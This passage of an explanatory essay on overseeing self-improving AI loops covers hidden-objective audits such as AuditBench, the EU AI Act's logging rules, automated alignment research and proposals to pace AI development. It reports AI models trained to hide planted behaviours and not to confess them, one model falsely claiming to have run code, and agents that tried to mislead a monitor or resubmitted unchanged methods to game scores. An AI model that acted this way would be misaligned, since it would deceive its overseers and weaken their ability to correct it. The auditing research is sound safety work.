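$$\pi=p(R).$$

A planner that maximises $R$ chooses the same actions as one that minimises $-R$. The refunds therefore fit both an agent that wants happy customers and plans well, and an agent that wants unhappy customers and always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second, absurd explanation, because both can be about equally simple. People have to add assumptions about how the agent plans, and observing more of its behaviour can't supply them.

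In practice, some assumptions about a language model are reasonable. For example, if it can explain which reply a customer would like, it is unlikely to be choosing the opposite by mistake. Its written reasoning may also give clues to its goals, if it reports that reasoning honestly. But several plausible goals can still fit the evidence.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden objective that involved exploiting its reward, then had four teams try to find it. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

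*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such tests repeatable with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

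| Investigator's tools | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Prompts | 35.5% |
| A helper model that also writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | Prompts without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |

Access to the models' internals helped with some models, but the investigator often followed misleading clues. Success also varied with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and then with an explicit penalty for confessing.

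Better tools can improve these figures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changes internal activity in a different way and reports success rates of 83–91%, compared with 42–44% without it. The test covered only models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and such models are generally easier to audit.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of a fictional dessert. It found internal features associated with each objective, and suppressing them eliminated the planted behaviour. But the experiment used prompts known to bring out each objective, which someone auditing a loop whose goals have drifted might not have.

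The approach of Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, doesn't require auditors to know what triggers a behaviour. They train the model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a fraction of the trainable parameters to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has a hidden tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. They measure this by

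$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{behaviour score after limited training}}{\text{behaviour score after full training}}.$$

One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters recovered 64% of the score for that behaviour, but none of the score for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model.

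Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven of the smaller AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, but they had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly. They didn't compare the method with alternatives in a realistic audit. An auditor using the method also needs permission to train the model and a good guess about what to look for.

In a self-sustaining loop, the operators could run the same test on the starting version of the model for comparison. They should also test unrelated behaviours, in case self-training has made the model faster at learning everything.

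A failed search for a goal is weaker evidence that the goal is absent when the agent reveals little. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits without access to internals succeeded more often on models that mentioned their planted bias (correlation 0.79). A goal that emerges gradually in a loop may also be less distinct than one that researchers plant. Records of which tasks and rewards changed could give auditors somewhere to start.

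### Prediction as the test of legibility

A proposed goal should help people predict something they haven't already seen. For the refund agent, they can look for situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions:

| Possible goal | Customer prefers an exchange | Agent knows there will be no rating | Refund needs a long form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | Offers the exchange | Still gives helpful refunds | Fills in the form if the customer benefits |
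| High ratings | Offers the exchange | Gives fewer refunds | Fills in the form if it will raise the rating |
| Short conversations | Chooses whichever is quicker | Carries on as before | Avoids the refund |
| Following the note | Gives a refund | Carries on as before | Fills in the form |

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply this standard to explanations of individual behaviours. In one example, a model misread the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, so they replaced them with "a" and "b". As this explanation predicted, the error became much rarer, appearing in only one of 30 attempts.

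They then gave another model a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Three interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, didn't improve its predictions. Similar tools had helped find planted behaviours in earlier tests, but those successes may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Asking the agent to predict its own behaviour isn't a shortcut to understanding its goals either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. With the same training data, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself, so they found no sign that a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour.

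The same approach can test an agent's goals. One person writes down the goal from the record, and another chooses 100 new situations, including some in which the leading candidate goals predict different actions. One group of readers then predicts the agent's actions from its past behaviour alone, while a second group also sees the stated goal. If the first group gets 62 right and the second gets 85, seeing the stated goal has improved accuracy by 23 percentage points. Without the first group, an accuracy of 85% might show only that the agent's actions are easy to guess.

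Operators would have to repeat the test as the agent changes. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about \$1–2 each, so running 100 on each version would cost \$100–200. If the loop produced a new version every hour, that would come to \$2,400–4,800 a day, so operators might test only the versions they plan to deploy. They should also report results for high-stakes situations separately, because an accurate account of how an agent handles refunds may be useless for predicting whether it would steal a password.

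### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require much less than the record described here. Article 12 of the AI Act requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene or stop it.

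As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

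Many self-training agents could fall outside these rules. An ordinary refund agent, for example, probably isn't high-risk. The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a loop could complete hundreds of cycles before the logging duties begin.

Article 12 doesn't specifically require a record of parent versions, discarded tasks, scores or the data behind each update, even for a high-risk agent that keeps training while in use. Other parts of the Act require general documentation of how the provider trained the system, but not a separate record of every cycle. Zhao also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the records needed to check a particular claim, so the agent's own software could produce the only log.

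The six-month minimum could also be too short, because an hourly loop completes about 4,400 cycles in that time. If the operators then deleted the oldest logs, they could lose the conversation that first taught the agent to give unrequested refunds, even though the agent was still giving them.

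## Who could do the overseeing, and should such a loop be run?

Complete records help only if someone reads them, and a fast loop produces more than people can read. The loop in the earlier monitoring example took 10,000 actions an hour, while its reviewers checked 200 a day. If every change had to wait for those reviewers, they would soon feel pressure to approve work they hadn't read. An approval carries at most one bit of information about what people want, and none if it is automatic.

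More time wouldn't help people oversee work they can't follow. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple system, people will find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe. The AI might sincerely want people's opinion and still get nothing useful from them, which Conitzer compares to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey.

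Some researchers would keep people involved in every stage of the work, and others would have AI systems do much of the overseeing. Some companies want to proceed as long as outsiders can check their safety claims. A growing number of people, including many who work at these companies, think nobody should run such a loop yet.

### Keeping people in the research

Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. Under this approach, which they call co-improvement, people would build the first system and then work with it on its successors. People and AI would together choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and develop the values that the next system should have. Weston and Foerster want developers to measure how well models collaborate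 on research and train them to do it better, much as developers have done with coding.

They expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and current AI systems are good at different things. They also expect it to be safer because people can steer at each step, while a system working alone might pursue a badly specified goal that ignores human needs. Their position paper contains no experiments testing either claim.

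The obvious objection to human oversight is that people are slow. If human decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, speeding up the AI can make the project at most ten times as fast. Anthropic reports that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people, so removing the waits could make those sessions up to five times as fast. A company that kept its people involved might fall behind one that didn't. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, so waiting for people would hold up more work while they contributed less.

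People could reply that they don't need to take part in every step, only in deciding which problems matter and what counts as success. This gives up some of the claim about speed but keeps most of the claim about safety. The arrangement works only if people understand what they are deciding. A team could test this by planting faults in the proposals its reviewers receive. If the reviewers approved 16 out of 20 faulty proposals, their approval would be little more than a formality.

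### Letting AI systems do the alignment work

The best evidence that AI can take over some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

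Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.

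For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

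The agents made progress on all ten faults, and for each one their best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the faults in nearly all the longer simulated conversations tested.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points,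 the highest would look about five points better than it was.

Another of their results is relevant to co-improvement. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that people's ideas may not speed up this kind of research. However, all the agents had read the same published literature, which already contains many human ideas, and people had chosen the faults and the tests.

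A smaller experiment came closer to having one AI prepare its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on simulated conversations that covered all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may be too high because Sonnet had used the same kind of conversation to choose its data. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

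The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't think these agents were trying very hard to avoid detection.

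### Why automated alignment research could mislead people

Three months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that handing alignment research over to AI agents could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence on whether the next is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Much of this work has no clear test of success, and people's judgement of it is unreliable. For example, someone has to decide how much we can learn about a far more capable model from an honesty test on a small one.

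Training agents to produce research that people approve of will remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, a dangerous agent could be wrongly judged safe and put to work before anyone discovered the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that the next agent has a hidden goal. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, that there is a 10% chance it is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability is then

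$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.5\approx0.051.$$

That is about fifty times higher, and another hundred papers relying on the same assumption would still leave it at 5%. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can check them for shared assumptions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that already had established tests so that success wouldn't depend on human opinion, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. Automated researchers could probably help with a known problem, such as the loss of refusals after self-training, and at about \$4 an hour they are much cheaper than people. But someone first had to identify the fault and build a test for it. If a loop developed a new kind of fault, somebody would still have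 to notice it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults appear only when an agent works for days. An automated researcher can try hundreds of fixes that take half an hour each in the time it takes to run a few tests that last days.

Conitzer objects that if we fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher becomes our last piece of alignment work. This objection doesn't apply if people keep part of the job. He accepts that some automated help would be better than none if people start the process anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. To find out how far to trust the agents' judgement, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that people could give them the notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then compare their conclusions with what the researchers found.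 This would show how well agents judge problems that people have solved, but it would be a weaker guide to how well they judge problems that only a much more capable agent will pose.

### Proceeding if outsiders can check

A developer could instead have to justify each stage with a safety case before going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to developing a model as well as releasing it. This matters because a loop could run inside a company for months before anyone outside used the result.

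The operators of the customer service agent that learned to give unnecessary refunds, for example, might claim that another month of self-training won't cause serious harm. They could support this by showing that the payment service blocks refunds above \$100, that the monitor caught 19 of 20 planted faults, and that the automatic stop worked in last week's drill. An outsider could check each of these. Since the agent changes in every cycle, the operators should rely mainly on parts of the system that it can't change, such as the payment limit. They should also state what would end the permission to continue, such as a failed drill or a new tool.

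OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. It had required an alignment evaluation before its Astra model could be used more widely within the company, and said it would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough. As described, this arrangement leaves the company to judge its own evidence.

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting, employee-like access to a company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator who saw only the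 finished model could miss a change the loop had made and later learned to hide.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for its competitors, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other two steps are common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments, which he expects to be much harder.

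Evaluators can report a problem without having the power to stop the work. Giving them access also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Honest evaluators could also accept a safety case that is wrong, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he rejects the view, which he attributes to Amodei, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

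Amodei replies that the risk depends on how companies build and test their models. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce it. Outside checks have already found things that companies missed, including the weakness at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. In an earlier essay, covered by The Decoder, Amodei also called for mandatory outside tests, including tests of automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, which embedded evaluators can't do.

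How much a check protects people depends largely on when it takes place. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk responded to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect its potential users, but it would not stop a loop that keeps training and using the model inside the company.

### Leaving the loop open

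On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The letter warns that AI capabilities may soon grow faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

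The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, went further in a 2025 statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 in all. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets the ban as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, it wouldn't affect a small loop like VisPlay.

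In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Conitzer quotes him as saying that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

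It is hard to say what would have to change before closing the loop was reasonable. In October, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list concrete, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others produced a long one, ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI.

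Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a better version of today's AI, which would mostly affect computer systems. Others imagined AI that builds and runs its own factories, or that thinks in ways people can't understand. Better computer security would help a lot in the first case and very little in the last. He wants people to be able to think clearly about these possibilities before anyone starts such a loop.

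Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Leaving the loop open wouldn't end AI-assisted medical research, but could slow it. Some critics doubt that AI will be able to improve itself any time soon, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports. If they are right, a rule against closing the loop would have few drawbacks for now, because nobody could close it anyway.

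The usual argument against holding back is that somebody else will go ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may be necessary but feel unable to slow down alone.

### Is starting the loop a Prisoner's Dilemma?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this description with a game between two parties, who could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each loop also causes expected damage $r$ to both parties, and the damage from two loops adds up. Your result is then:

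| | The other party starts | The other party doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You start | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| You don't | $-r$ | $0$ |

Whatever the other party does, starting changes your result by $1-r$, so you gain by starting if $r$ is below 1. If both start, each gets $1-2r$, which is a loss if $r$ is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only if $r$ is between 1/2 and 1.

At $r=3/4$, each party gains 1/4 by starting, but when both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. At $r=1/4$, both start and both benefit. At $r=3/2$, starting hurts the party that does it even if nobody else starts, so competition doesn't justify starting.

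The game changes if the second loop adds no danger. This could happen if self-improvement of this kind either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Your result if both parties start is then $1-r$. With $r=3/2$, you do better by starting if the other party starts (−1/2 rather than −3/2) and by holding back if they hold back (0 rather than −1/2). This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both sides want to cooperate as long as they can count on each other. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well light them too, though both would prefer a house without candles.

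These games need different remedies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at $r=3/4$, each party would want to start even if it knew the other wouldn't, so an agreement needs a penalty of more than 1/4. In the Stag Hunt, reliable evidence that the other party is holding back is enough, and embedded evaluators could help provide it. If the dangers from the two parties don't add together, a Prisoner's Dilemma can't occur, because a party would start alone only if $r$ were below 1, and then both would benefit from starting. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two versions.

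The parties may also disagree about $r$. A company that believes $r$ is 1/4 will start whatever its rivals do, and only better evidence about the danger, or a law, would change its decision. The game also leaves out everyone else, so two companies could both profit from starting while the public bore damage that neither of them counted.

### Which duties are binding?

Existing law mostly requires developers to assess and disclose risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Neither law bans a self-sustaining loop. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

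These rules can apply to models that only a company's own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, covers some of its internal models where there is a risk that a model could get around oversight. OpenAI describes other internal safety practices as going beyond what the law requires.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
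| Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents in California | Binding on large developers |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk in the EU | Binding on providers of the most capable models |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's alignment evaluation before wider internal use | Company policy |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build later ones | Company policy |
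| Mandatory outside tests and an agency that can block models | Proposed by Amodei |
| International tools for slowing automated AI development | Requested in the employees' letter |

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promised in its framework to allow embedded evaluators would risk a fine if it shut them out, though it could change the framework first.

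In November, Amodei set out principles for new legislation in a second essay. According to Mowshowitz, the essay names five elements that legislation should include at a minimum, and it opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws. If Congress followed that advice, a state could still adopt stricter rules, such as requiring people to approve each new version of a self-improving system.
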